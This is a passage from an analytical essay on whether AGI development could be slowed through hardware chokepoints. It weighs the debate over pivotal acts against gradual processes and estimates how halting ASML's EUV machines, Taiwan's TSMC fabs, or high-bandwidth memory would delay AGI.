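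Yudkowsky's complaint about vagueness applies more to Critch's immune system than to controls on fabs. He also asked how the system would watch every computer in the world, and who would keep the authority in charge friendly to its own citizens. Inspecting a few chip plants is much less intrusive than monitoring every computer. But the chips already installed would still need some form of monitoring, so Yudkowsky's questions still apply to them.

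Bensinger objected to Critch calling a distributed process "safer" than a single act, because the word can mean either that the process is less likely to cause a disaster or that a disaster is less likely to happen at all. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators reduced the harm that faulty tests could do by keeping new tests off the market, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful AI project that renounced pivotal acts might never cause a catastrophe itself, but a careless competitor could cause one a few years later.

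Bensinger also welcomed sensible, non-adversarial ways to slow AGI research in general. But he thought extra hurdles would be suicidal once a careful group was close to finishing an AGI, because he expected careful groups to be slower than careless ones already. An agreed limit on chip production is the kind of slowdown he welcomed if it comes early. A late limit might stop a careful group from buying the chips it needed while a careless rival worked from a stockpile.

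He did not object to pivotal processes themselves and wanted people to discuss both options. He worried that calling pivotal acts villainous would leave humanity unprepared if one turned out to be necessary. One participant answered that the concept of a pivotal act narrows the search by leaving out plans made of many small shifts, such as a process that gets another 20 per cent of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. They put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at only 2 to 5 per cent. Limits on chip production could also come about through small shifts, with tighter rules for buyers one year and inspections the next.

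### Few sites and few signatures

The chip industry's concentration helps both sides of this argument because there are few sites to reach for someone acting alone and few parties to persuade for someone seeking an agreement. The commenter who asked about bombing fabs in June 2022 also suggested that a small number of people in the US and Chinese governments, perhaps along with some chip and software companies, could negotiate a slowdown in hardware if they were convinced. The commenter compared this to nuclear non-proliferation.

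The concentration also makes Critch's distinction between acts and processes less clear. If one company makes almost all AI chips, the government with authority over it could stop most of the world's production with one order. If the halt lasted long enough, that order would be a pivotal act. Some of Critch's objections would not apply, because the officials enforcing the order would be following the law. Others would apply in full, because the change would be sudden and would alarm every country that depended on the chips.

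Each refusal matters more when there are few parties. If a hundred equal producers agreed to stop and one refused, the holdout would keep 1 per cent of the world's capacity. With three equal producers, it would keep a third and could charge the other two producers' customers as much as they would pay. So the last supplier to sign has the most to gain by refusing, and the others may have to compensate or threaten it. Negotiators would have fewer governments to persuade, but they would need every one of them to agree.

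### The people who would rebuild

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about threats to human survival, criticized the focus on hardware. Writing after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Barten asked what would stop people from making new GPUs after the old ones were burned. Barten argued that people who had not been told the reason for a ban would find it unacceptable and rebel, so whoever imposed it would have to suppress them forever. In Barten's view, an AI powerful enough to do that could prevent rival AIs in many ways besides targeting GPUs. Barten concluded that the core of the traditional pivotal act is social and oppressive.

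Barten is only partly right to consider this suppression an unstated part of the plan. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that a pivotal version must also prevent new GPU systems, but he did not explain how people would live under such a ban or what would happen to those who resisted it.

The objection applies to fabs as well. After an attack, engineers would still know how to make chips, customers would still want them, and governments would have a new reason to build plants they could defend. But a ban on new fabs would take much less policing than a ban on assembling GPU systems, because it would mean stopping only a few large construction projects, which take years and are hard to conceal. The ban would still need public support for as long as it lasted, and people who had just lost their supply of new phones and computers would be hard to win over.

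Barten proposes instead that an aligned superintelligence harmlessly demonstrate its capabilities, explain the danger and how regulation could reduce it, and then switch itself off. People would then decide whether to regulate AI and its hardware. This avoids the permanent suppression, but it assumes that someone has already built a superintelligence that is safe to run, the step Yudkowsky considers least likely to succeed. People might also choose not to regulate. Barten's organisation already works to inform the public, which does not require a superintelligence.

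## EUV lithography machines and their single maker

Governments would have to watch construction sites around the world to keep people from rebuilding fabs. They could instead cut off the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which leading-edge fabs need and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. But fabs keep these machines for many years, so ending production of them would take a long time to have much effect.

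### How the machine prints a layer

A chip consists of many layers of circuitry, which the fab builds one at a time. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025, describes the cycle for a single layer:

1. The fab deposits a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on a silicon wafer.
2. It coats the wafer with photoresist, a substance that reacts to light.
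3. The lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern.
5. Reactive gases etch away the excess material and leave the pattern behind.
6. For some layers, the fab fires ions into the wafer to adjust its electrical properties.
7. The fab removes the remaining photoresist and begins the next layer.

A wafer can take up to six months to become finished chips. The third step limits how small the features can be, according to a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

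CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how well the optics gather and focus it. The factor k₁ covers the other improvements a chipmaker can make to the process. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and the table uses 0.3.

| Type of machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest structure in one exposure |
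|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

Names such as "3-nanometre process" label generations of technology and do not give the size of any feature. DUV machines can print finer features than the table shows by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and causes more defects.

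EUV light is hard to make and handle. According to the energy analytics firm Enverus, the machine fires a laser 50,000 times a second at tiny droplets of molten tin. The tin turns into plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors direct the light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, then shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The machine exposes one small area, moves the wafer and exposes the next. ASML rates its current standard model at 220 wafers an hour.

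Even in an advanced chip, DUV machines print most of the layers. Fabs keep EUV for the finest and most critical ones.

### Why nobody else sells one

ASML started in 1984 as a spin-off from the Dutch electronics company Philips. It introduced its present line of EUV machines in 2013 and shipped the first one for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. Although ASML already understood EUV, it needed almost ten years of work on the High-NA version before a machine met its full specification. It expects chipmakers to start using High-NA machines for volume production in 2027.

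ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. It developed the High-NA optics with Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany. longform.social, a blog that analyses company accounts, describes Zeiss as ASML's sole optics supplier and expects its capacity to limit ASML's for the foreseeable future. By the end of 2025, ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion, partly to pay for expansion. According to the blog, ASML concedes in its annual report that EUV components are too unusual and complex for second suppliers to make economic sense.

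Even if a competitor obtained all the parts, it would still have to make them work together. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the main obstacle. The machine has to hold tolerances that are often smaller than an atom across thousands of interdependent processes. A small error in alignment, temperature, vibration or cleanliness lowers the share of working chips and can ruin the whole process. Engineers learn to control these errors largely by trial and error, which ASML has been doing for decades.

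ASML employs more than 44,000 people and spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. A commercial rival would have to spend for years without revenue, then persuade chipmakers to trust an unproven machine. A government seeking its own supply would not need to make a profit, which is why the only serious attempt is in China.

### Output, price and orders

ASML's *Financial performance* lists sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, four of them High-NA. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 for the year. It planned to add 30 per cent in 2027 and was looking into adding another 30 per cent in 2028, which would raise annual capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

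By October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet expected ASML's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). He said ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30 per cent increase. Some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and even 2030. The increases announced in July need no new clean rooms, according to Statementdog's transcript of ASML's call with investors, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September for later growth, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

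A standard EUV machine costs around €200 million, and a High-NA machine costs much more. At the end of 2025, ASML had unfilled orders worth €38.8 billion, of which €25.5 billion was for EUV. If the EUV orders were all for standard machines at that price, they would amount to about 128 machines, or two years' output at the 2026 rate.

Estimates of the number of EUV machines in use come from outside ASML. One is about 300, and Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year*, from a little-known website, gives roughly 280. ASML sold 92 in 2024 and 2025, so nearly a third of the world's EUV machines are only a few years old. They are likely to last, since about 95 per cent of the lithography systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years still work.

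### If the machines stopped coming

An EUV machine adds to what fabs can make every year it runs. In March 2026, Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated on the Dwarkesh podcast how many gigawatts of AI computing each machine supports. The gigawatts measure the electrical power that the chips draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

Kandek (2026) calculates that making a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, would occupy 3.5 EUV machines for a year. The chips require about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from the 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each wafer passes through EUV machines several times, for a total of about 2 million passes.

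At that rate, if they print nothing else, the 65 machines of 2026 can support 19 gigawatts of new AI chips a year, and the 300 in use can support 86. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, another set of notes on the interview, gives a ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year by 2030, when there might be about 700 machines.

The estimate of 3.5 machines per gigawatt may be too high. Two million passes a year on 3.5 machines is about 65 wafers an hour per machine, running nonstop, which is less than a third of the rated speed of ASML's current model. Older machines are slower, all machines stop for maintenance, and fabs often use longer exposures than the rating assumes. But if the average machine reached 110 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need only about two machines, and the 300 in use could support more than 140 gigawatts a year.

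Suppose ASML stopped making EUV machines at the end of 2026 but kept servicing those in use. The table assumes that there were 300 machines at the start of 2026, that ASML delivers 65 that year, that without the halt it would deliver 85 in 2027 and 110 in each later year, and that no machines wear out.

| End of year | Machines if production continues | Machines if production stops | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
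| 2026 | 365 | 365 | none |
| 2027 | 450 | 365 | 19% |
| 2028 | 560 | 365 | 35% |
| 2029 | 670 | 365 | 46% |
| 2030 | 780 | 365 | 53% |

Chip buyers would notice each shortfall about a year later, because a new production line needs more than a year after a machine arrives to get chips into shops, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. Chip output would be almost the same in 2027 as without the halt and up to a fifth lower in 2028, and it would not fall to half the expected level until about 2031. Even then, fabs would be making more chips than when the halt began, because the last machines delivered would have come into use.

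AI companies would probably feel the limit later than other buyers. They took only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies in 2025, and they can outbid most other customers. If their demand for wafers doubled every year, it would equal about 24 per cent of 2025's output in 2026, 48 per cent in 2027 and 96 per cent in 2028. A fleet frozen at 365 machines could still meet the 2028 demand, with a fifth of its capacity left for everything else. Phones and personal computers would run short first. Kandek notes that TSMC and others are already making fewer mobile chips and more AI chips, and that high-end phones are getting more expensive. The limit could come sooner in memory, which also uses EUV and where AI already takes a larger share.

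ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster, which would soften the effect further. Service and upgrades together brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 10 per cent gain in speed across 365 machines would be worth about 36 new ones, more than half of a year's production. A government that wanted to stop growth in chipmaking would therefore have to ban upgrades as well as new machines. Chip designers would also continue to get more computing from each wafer. If the halt extended to servicing, existing machines would begin to fail and output would drop much sooner.

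2ooks lists the bottlenecks that Patel expects in AI hardware: logic wafers and memory from 2026, then EUV machines between 2028 and 2030. Those dates fit the table. Fouquet's warning about 2027 and 2028 also fits, because chipmakers order machines for chips they hope to sell a year or more after delivery. Someone who expects AGI within two years would therefore gain almost nothing from stopping ASML. The halt would be more useful to someone who expects AGI in fifteen years, since by then it would have kept chip production far below its expected level for a decade.

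The effect would also wear off slowly. ASML could not catch up as quickly as a fab does after an earthquake, because it already expects to sell every machine it can make through 2028. A two-year halt starting in 2027 would mean about 195 fewer machines. If ASML then returned to making 110 a year, the number in use would stay about 195 lower than it would have been without the halt, until ASML could expand its factories beyond what it had planned before the halt. The delay would be shorter if suppliers kept making parts during the halt.

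### China's prototype

China cannot buy EUV machines because the Netherlands, at American urging, has blocked their export to China since 2019. China's attempt to build its own is the best available evidence of how long it would take to replace ASML.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers reportedly helped by taking apart older machines and studying the components. Reuters said the government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cautioned in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that Beijing has often overstated its progress in chipmaking equipment. Even if the Reuters report is accurate, CNAS expected no commercially viable machine before 2030.

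The prototype had still produced no chips by August 2026 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Two months later Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, showed a prototype of an EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of its parts came from China. The company expects to sell it commercially between 2029 and 2031. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the source produces 15 watts and sees power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems. The sources in ASML's production machines deliver several hundred watts. Exposures take longer when less light reaches the wafer, so a machine built around the Chinese source might process fewer than ten wafers an hour.

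A light source is also only one part of the machine. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects have to show results and can use a prototype to attract more money. Ahn points out that Esol, a South Korean company that makes light sources for inspection equipment, could also say it had developed an EUV source and printed a pattern with it. He thinks the achievement means little for commercial chip production.

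Ahn also recalls that China announced a DUV machine several years ago, and had not heard of any factory using it for mass production. But in July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that a company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines for delivery to major Chinese chipmakers that year. China's announcements may still come true years later.

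The forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. A prototype that makes one working chip in 2028 would meet the government's target, and Ahn could still be right that no fab will be able to rely on a Chinese EUV machine before the late 2030s. ASML took five years to get from the first machine in its current line to one suitable for high-volume manufacturing. If the Chinese prototype had been as advanced in 2025 as ASML's machine was in 2013, the same pace would lead to a production machine in 2030. It was probably less advanced, since it had not made any chips.

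China would then need many machines. James compares its planned output of five DUV machines a year with ASML's 130. At five EUV machines a year, China would need thirteen years to match what ASML can make in 2026. Five machines as fast as ASML's would support about 1.4 gigawatts of new AI chips a year. That is a small share of world output, but it could matter a lot if every other country had agreed to stop. One gigawatt of Rubin chips provides far more computing power than anyone had when GPT-4 was new, so a single country could pursue AGI with a chip supply too small for a phone maker.

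### What a diverted machine would be worth

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it, and by the end of July nobody had published evidence for the accusation.

If a machine did arrive, Chinese engineers could use it to make chips or try to copy it. Patel estimates that it would support less than a third of a gigawatt of AI chips a year, and it would run only as long as they could find parts and maintain it without ASML's help. Copying the machine would be more valuable than using it to make chips, but also harder.

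Gilli and colleagues accept that access to a machine could speed up work on individual components and reveal some of ASML's design choices. But they argue that it would not give a manufacturer the other things it needs: knowledge of how to integrate the systems, experience of earlier failures, working relationships with suppliers and the ability to maintain the finished product. An engineer can measure a mirror without learning how Zeiss polished it or how ASML keeps it aligned while nearby parts move and heat up.

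The record so far supports their argument. The laboratory that built the 2025 prototype reportedly had older ASML machines to study, but the prototype had made no chips by the following summer. The argument is weaker when applied to hiring, because experienced engineers bring some of the missing knowledge with them, and the laboratory had hired former ASML staff. Hiring a few dozen specialists can save years of failed experiments, although it does not recreate 5,100 suppliers.

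Gilli and colleagues also ask whether China could match ASML in performance and scale. A state that wanted AI chips only for its own use could accept a machine that was slow, unreliable and very expensive to run, so the most optimistic dates matter more for an AGI halt than for ASML's shareholders.

A halt at ASML could make its machines easier to copy. Thousands of engineers would have no new machines to build, and many suppliers would lose their largest customer. Chinese companies would have a strong incentive to hire the engineers and buy from the suppliers. The Dutch government could restrict such transfers, but containing knowledge spread across several countries would be harder than controlling a few dozen very large shipments a year. Paying ASML and its suppliers to keep their staff would help, but it would cost billions of euros a year.

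### One order from The Hague

The Dutch government's power over exports covers nearly all of ASML's EUV deliveries, because chipmakers run almost all of the machines outside the Netherlands. Germany has similar power through Zeiss, which makes the optics, and CNAS recommends bringing Germany into the alliance on chip controls for that reason. Either government could halt production by itself, so an agreement to stop would be unusually hard for one of them to break.

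The cost would fall heavily on the Netherlands. ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, and its customers include the world's most valuable chipmakers. But no fab would have to close, and no buyer would lose chips it already receives. Governments could find this easier to accept than an order to shut TSMC's plants.

The same delay makes the order easy to undo. The Netherlands holds a general election at least every four years, so the policy would have to survive a change of government before it had cut chip output by half. Until then, critics could point to ASML's lost sales, while supporters could show only a small reduction in computing power. ASML would still have its buildings, designs and most of its staff, so it could restart production as soon as a new government allowed it. This chokepoint has the fewest suppliers of any in AI hardware, but controlling them would take the longest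 to affect anyone building AGI.

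## Leading-edge fabs in Taiwan and the time to replace them

Stopping TSMC's fabs would affect AI companies much sooner than stopping ASML, because the fabs make the processors themselves. TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips, according to *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. *Building the Pause Button*, from PauseAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, gives roughly the same share for modern AI chips. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that almost all AI companies work with TSMC (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

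Only a few of TSMC's sites make its most advanced chips. The table relies on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), an account of TSMC's October call.

| Site | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | Since late 2025 |
| Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm and 5 nm | Running, with new 3 nm fabs due in the first half of 2027 and of 2028 |
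| Phoenix, Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Phoenix, second fab | 3 nm | Due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 3 nm | Due in 2028 |
| Phoenix, third fab | 2 nm and its successor A16 | Due by the end of the decade |

Most AI chips are currently fabricated in Tainan. Nvidia's Rubin generation uses mainly 3-nanometre wafers and some 5-nanometre ones, and the 2-nanometre process brought in only 8 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's Arizona fab already produces chips on a large scale, and Apple expects to get more than 100 million from it in 2026. Japan will not add to leading-edge supply until 2028, because Kumamoto's first fab makes older types of chip.

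Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other companies with comparable processes, and they account for most of the remaining 10 per cent. Wei calls Intel a formidable competitor, and Tesla has signed contracts with Samsung. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the world would still have the output of these two companies and of TSMC's first Arizona fab.

Taiwan's share will probably shrink. Once TSMC finishes all its announced Arizona fabs, they will have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. At a forum recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *Reimagining Supply Chains for National Resiliency* (2025), Darío Gil, then IBM's head of research, estimated that the United States would have at best 20 to 30 per cent of the world's advanced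 logic capacity by the early 2030s.

### When new chips would run out

A leading-edge wafer usually takes three months or more to pass through the fab. This is consistent with the 87 days of inventory, including unfinished wafers, that TSMC reported in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

If Taiwan's government told TSMC to start no new wafers, the company could still finish the wafers already on the line. New AI chips might then keep reaching data centres for about ten months. If the fabs stopped suddenly, TSMC would lose the unfinished wafers, and the last chips would enter service about seven months later. Both estimates assume that the packaging plants keep running.

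If Taiwan's fabs suddenly stopped when the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, a stock growing 2.6-fold a year, chips already on their way would raise the total to about 35 million over the next seven months. If plants outside Taiwan then kept supplying a tenth of the original flow, the total would reach about 38 million two years after the stop, compared with 135 million if Taiwan's fabs had kept running.

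### What it takes to open a fab

Wei told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. The most experienced company in the business therefore needs three to five years for a single plant. He also said A14, the process after 2-nanometre, needs five to seven years, but that includes developing the technology. A replacement fab could use an existing process if engineers who knew it were available.

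Construction usually takes the longest. An advanced fab needs an enormous clean room with filtered air and a steady temperature, and reliable supplies of power, very pure water and gases. The clean room must be ready before staff from the machines' makers can install and adjust them.

Engineers then run test wafers and tune hundreds of steps until enough of the chips work. The new fab needs operators and technicians who already know the process, so TSMC trains them at its running fabs during construction. Customers also have to qualify their designs on the new line by checking that its chips perform as they should. The date a building is finished is therefore a poor guide to when the fab will have chips to sell.

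### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC says it chose Phoenix in 2020 and planned to spend $12 billion there. In December 2022, it expected the first fab to start production in 2024 (TSMC, 2022). A later US government schedule, published by NIST, the national standards agency, gave the first half of 2025. The fab reached volume production in late 2024, more than four years after the announcement, and the share of its chips that work is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

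The dates for the second fab make it possible to separate the stages.

| Stage of the second fab | Date | Time since construction began |
|---|---|---|
| Construction under way | December 2022 | – |
| Building finished | 2025 | Two to three years |
| Machines begin to move in | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Nearly four years |
| Volume production planned | Third quarter of 2027 | About four years and nine months |

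The move-in date comes from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC did not hurry for part of this time. It first planned to start production in 2026, then moved the date back to 2028. In January 2026 it brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). If the machines had gone in as soon as the building was ready, the project might have taken three to four years.

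TSMC has also become faster at building in Arizona. It broke ground on its third fab there in April 2025 (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab*, 2025) and plans to move machines into it in September 2027, less than two and a half years later.

Replacing Taiwan's fabs might take longer than building TSMC's fabs in Arizona. For Arizona, TSMC could send experienced engineers from Taiwan, train new staff in its working fabs, and rely on suppliers used to working with it. TSMC puts its newest process in Taiwan first because production has to work closely with research there. A company replacing fabs after a war might have none of this help.

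### Replacing many fabs at once

Losing all of Taiwan's advanced fabs would put pressure on every stage. Emergency spending would help more with some than with others.

| Stage | Effect of replacing many fabs at once | Effect of emergency spending |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Slower, because few contractors can build clean rooms | Faster, with quick permits and work around the clock |
| Machine delivery | Much slower, because suppliers cannot soon raise their output | Slightly faster, if governments redirect machines from other buyers |
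| Process tuning | Slower, if the engineers who know the process are missing | Little change, though a government could accept more defective chips |
| Trained staff | Much slower, because each new fab needs thousands of people | Slightly faster, with high pay and visas for Taiwanese engineers |
| Customer qualification | Slower for designs that move to another manufacturer | Faster, if customers accept more risk |

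A shortage of engineers with ten years' experience would probably be a tighter limit than money, and money could not fix it. The United States could borrow enough to build the fabs. TSMC's Arizona plans cost $265 billion. If that buys 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity, the other 70 per cent would cost about $620 billion, roughly ten times the company's capital budget for 2026. This estimate is high because the Arizona budget also covers packaging plants and fabs for older processes.

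The supply of EUV machines would limit how quickly Taiwan's fabs could be replaced, but it might not be the main constraint. Suppose Taiwan's fabs have half of the roughly 300 machines in use. From the start of 2027, ASML's planned output could replace those 150 in about nineteen months if no other customer received any. If the replacement fabs received half of the output, getting 150 machines would take about three years, which is no longer than construction. But a fab also needs many other kinds of machine, and a shortage of any one of them would delay it.

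Some replacements for Taiwan's fabs are already under way. In October 2026 TSMC had nearly 25 projects in progress around the world. It plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six plants elsewhere. If Taiwan's fabs were lost, the plants abroad could open long before any fab started after the loss.

AI companies would also compete for capacity at the surviving plants. They took 12 per cent of advanced logic dies in 2025, which is close to what the plants outside Taiwan can make. If those plants dropped their phone and computer customers, they might have enough capacity to match the AI industry's 2025 supply, though its needs have grown a lot since then. But Nvidia could not send a TSMC design to Samsung or Intel unchanged, because each company's process has its own design rules. Reworking and testing a large chip could easily take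 a year.

TSMC expects its Phoenix campus to make tens of thousands of wafers a month. At 20,000 a month on the 3-nanometre process, the campus could make enough wafers for about four gigawatts of Rubin chips a year, if it could get the memory and packaging. A government determined to build AGI could continue with those chips alone, so stopping chip production in Taiwan would have to be combined with some restriction on fabs elsewhere.

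### The debate over denying the fabs to China

People have discussed the loss of these fabs mainly because China might invade Taiwan. A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal proposed a "targeted scorched-earth strategy", in which the United States and Taiwan would threaten to make the island costly for China to hold by destroying TSMC's facilities. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later argued for destroying the fabs if China took them. He compared this to Britain sinking the French fleet after France surrendered to Nazi Germany.

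The Council on Foreign Relations considers threats to destroy Taiwan's fabs if China invades unnecessary and counterproductive. China wanted Taiwan before the island had a chip industry and would want it just as much if it were poor and agrarian. A government that chose war would already have accepted the economic cost, so the threat would not deter it. Such threats could also make Taiwanese people less willing to resist an invasion, and they help Chinese propaganda. In 2023 China's foreign minister accused Washington of secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan".

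The think tank mainly argues that nobody would need to destroy the fabs to keep China from using them. The fabs depend on American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for machines and maintenance. Washington could forbid these companies to support a captured fab, and its new owners would be unable to maintain the equipment. *DeepSeek and Taiwan*, an essay on an online forum, reaches a similar view. Its author had thought seizing the fabs might be China's fastest way to get advanced chips, but changed position because suppliers would withdraw and TSMC's engineers would flee.

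This argument is convincing if the aim is to keep China from building a lasting chip industry on captured fabs. It is less convincing if AGI is close, because a fab with spare parts and enough cooperative staff might run for some months after the suppliers left, and those months could matter. In 2024, news reports said ASML and TSMC could disable chipmaking machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. PauseAI mentions the machines' "remote kill-switches" and concludes that, in some ways, "the Pause button is already built".

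The fabs' dependence on American suppliers also gives the US government power over them in peacetime. It could order those companies to stop supplying and servicing TSMC, and production would decline as machines failed or drifted out of adjustment. Taiwan's government could end production faster by ordering TSMC to stop, but it would give up the island's most important industry, and TSMC and its customers would fight the decision.

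Rivalry over AI could put the fabs at risk. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that if Chinese leaders believed the United States was close to a breakthrough, they might look for ways to slow American progress. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war could start for other reasons before either government takes AGI seriously. It cites the prediction market Manifold, where the estimated chance of an invasion was about 22 per cent by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030. Losing Taiwan's chips would cost the United States an estimated 11 per cent of GDP within eight months, in addition to the deaths and destruction of the war.

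### How long AGI would be delayed

The delay depends on how close AGI is when the fabs stop. Suppose AGI arrives once hardware and methods together reach a certain level, so that better methods can make up for missing chips. If no new chips arrive after those already on their way, the delay is:

D = (T − p) × ln h / ln a

T is the number of years until AGI if the fabs keep running, and p is how long new chips keep arriving after they stop, here seven months. Each year, the amount of hardware would grow by a factor of h if the fabs kept running, here 2.6, and methods improve by a factor of a. The table compares two assumptions about how methods improve.

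| AGI expected without the loss | Delay if methods improve 3-fold a year | Delay if methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 4 months | 3 months |
| In 2 years | 15 months | 9 months |
| In 5 years | 46 months | 28 months |

If AGI is a year away, even losing all new chips delays it by only a few months. The longest delays in the table are overestimates, because companies would have replaced some of the fabs by then and plants outside Taiwan would have kept working. But researchers use chips to test new methods, so a shortage would probably also slow improvements in methods and lengthen every delay.

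One newsletter writer estimated that if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The writer expected recovery to take much longer than building a fab, partly because engineering know-how would be slow to rebuild. Samsung and Intel also depend on Taiwanese suppliers, so their plants could not carry on as normal.

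Fifteen years without normal chip production would delay AGI by less than 15 years, because chips already installed would keep running and methods would keep improving.

A group of forecasters assumed that losing TSMC would delay transformative AI by a few years, partly because Nvidia would need time to obtain capacity from Samsung. A reader objected that Nvidia had been using Samsung only a year earlier, so the forecast might exaggerate its dependence on TSMC. The objection is fair about how quickly a designer can change manufacturers, but Samsung would also have to serve TSMC's other customers, and it could not build new fabs any faster than TSMC could.

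Some amateur forecasts start from AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which a fictional American company automates AI research during 2027. One alternative version ended with a chip shortage that prevented AGI that year. A reviewer liked it but thought it stopped too soon and asked what would happen in 2028 and 2029. Another participant guessed that the leading American and Chinese projects would still reach similarly dangerous AI by 2030, even if a war destroyed Taiwan.

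*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) compares losing Taiwan in March 2026 with losing it that November. It assumes that the world's production of computing power grows 2.25-fold a year and that AI's share of it grows 1.5-fold, so production for AI grows about 3.4-fold. At that pace, factories would produce more than twice as much computing power for AI in November as in March. Both dates have passed, the fabs are still running, and AI companies have the additional chips.

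## High-bandwidth memory and chip packaging

AI chips use nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, so governments could limit either one and avoid most of the damage that closing TSMC's leading-edge fabs would do to other industries. Either limit would also cut the supply of new AI chips within months. But it would be easier to get around than a fab closure, because packaging lines take less time to build than fabs and designers can use slower memory.

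### Why the processor needs fast memory

An AI model is an enormous set of numbers, and the processor has to fetch them from memory before it can calculate with them. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token the processor has to read the model's numbers again, which takes at least

t = M / B

M is the amount of data to read, and B is the memory's bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second. According to SK Hynix figures reported by ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, a single stack delivers 0.5 terabytes a second with HBM2E, an older generation, and 2 terabytes a second with HBM4. A chip with eight stacks of HBM4 could read a 100-gigabyte model 160 times a second. With eight stacks of HBM2E, it could do so only 40 times a second, however fast its processor was.

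ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* explains that processors have improved faster than memory, so AI chips often sit idle waiting for data. The problem is smaller when a processor can reuse each number many times, as in the first part of training, when a model learns from existing text and the processor can handle many tokens together. Such reuse is harder when the model generates text, both for customers and later in training, when it practises tasks and learns from the results. A developer with slow memory could therefore still do the first part of training, at a higher cost, but would have more trouble with the rest.

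### How the stacks and packages are made

HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. A memory company makes it in four steps:

1. It produces DRAM dies on wafers in a memory fab.
2. It etches thousands of tiny holes through each die and fills them with metal, to form connections known as through-silicon vias.
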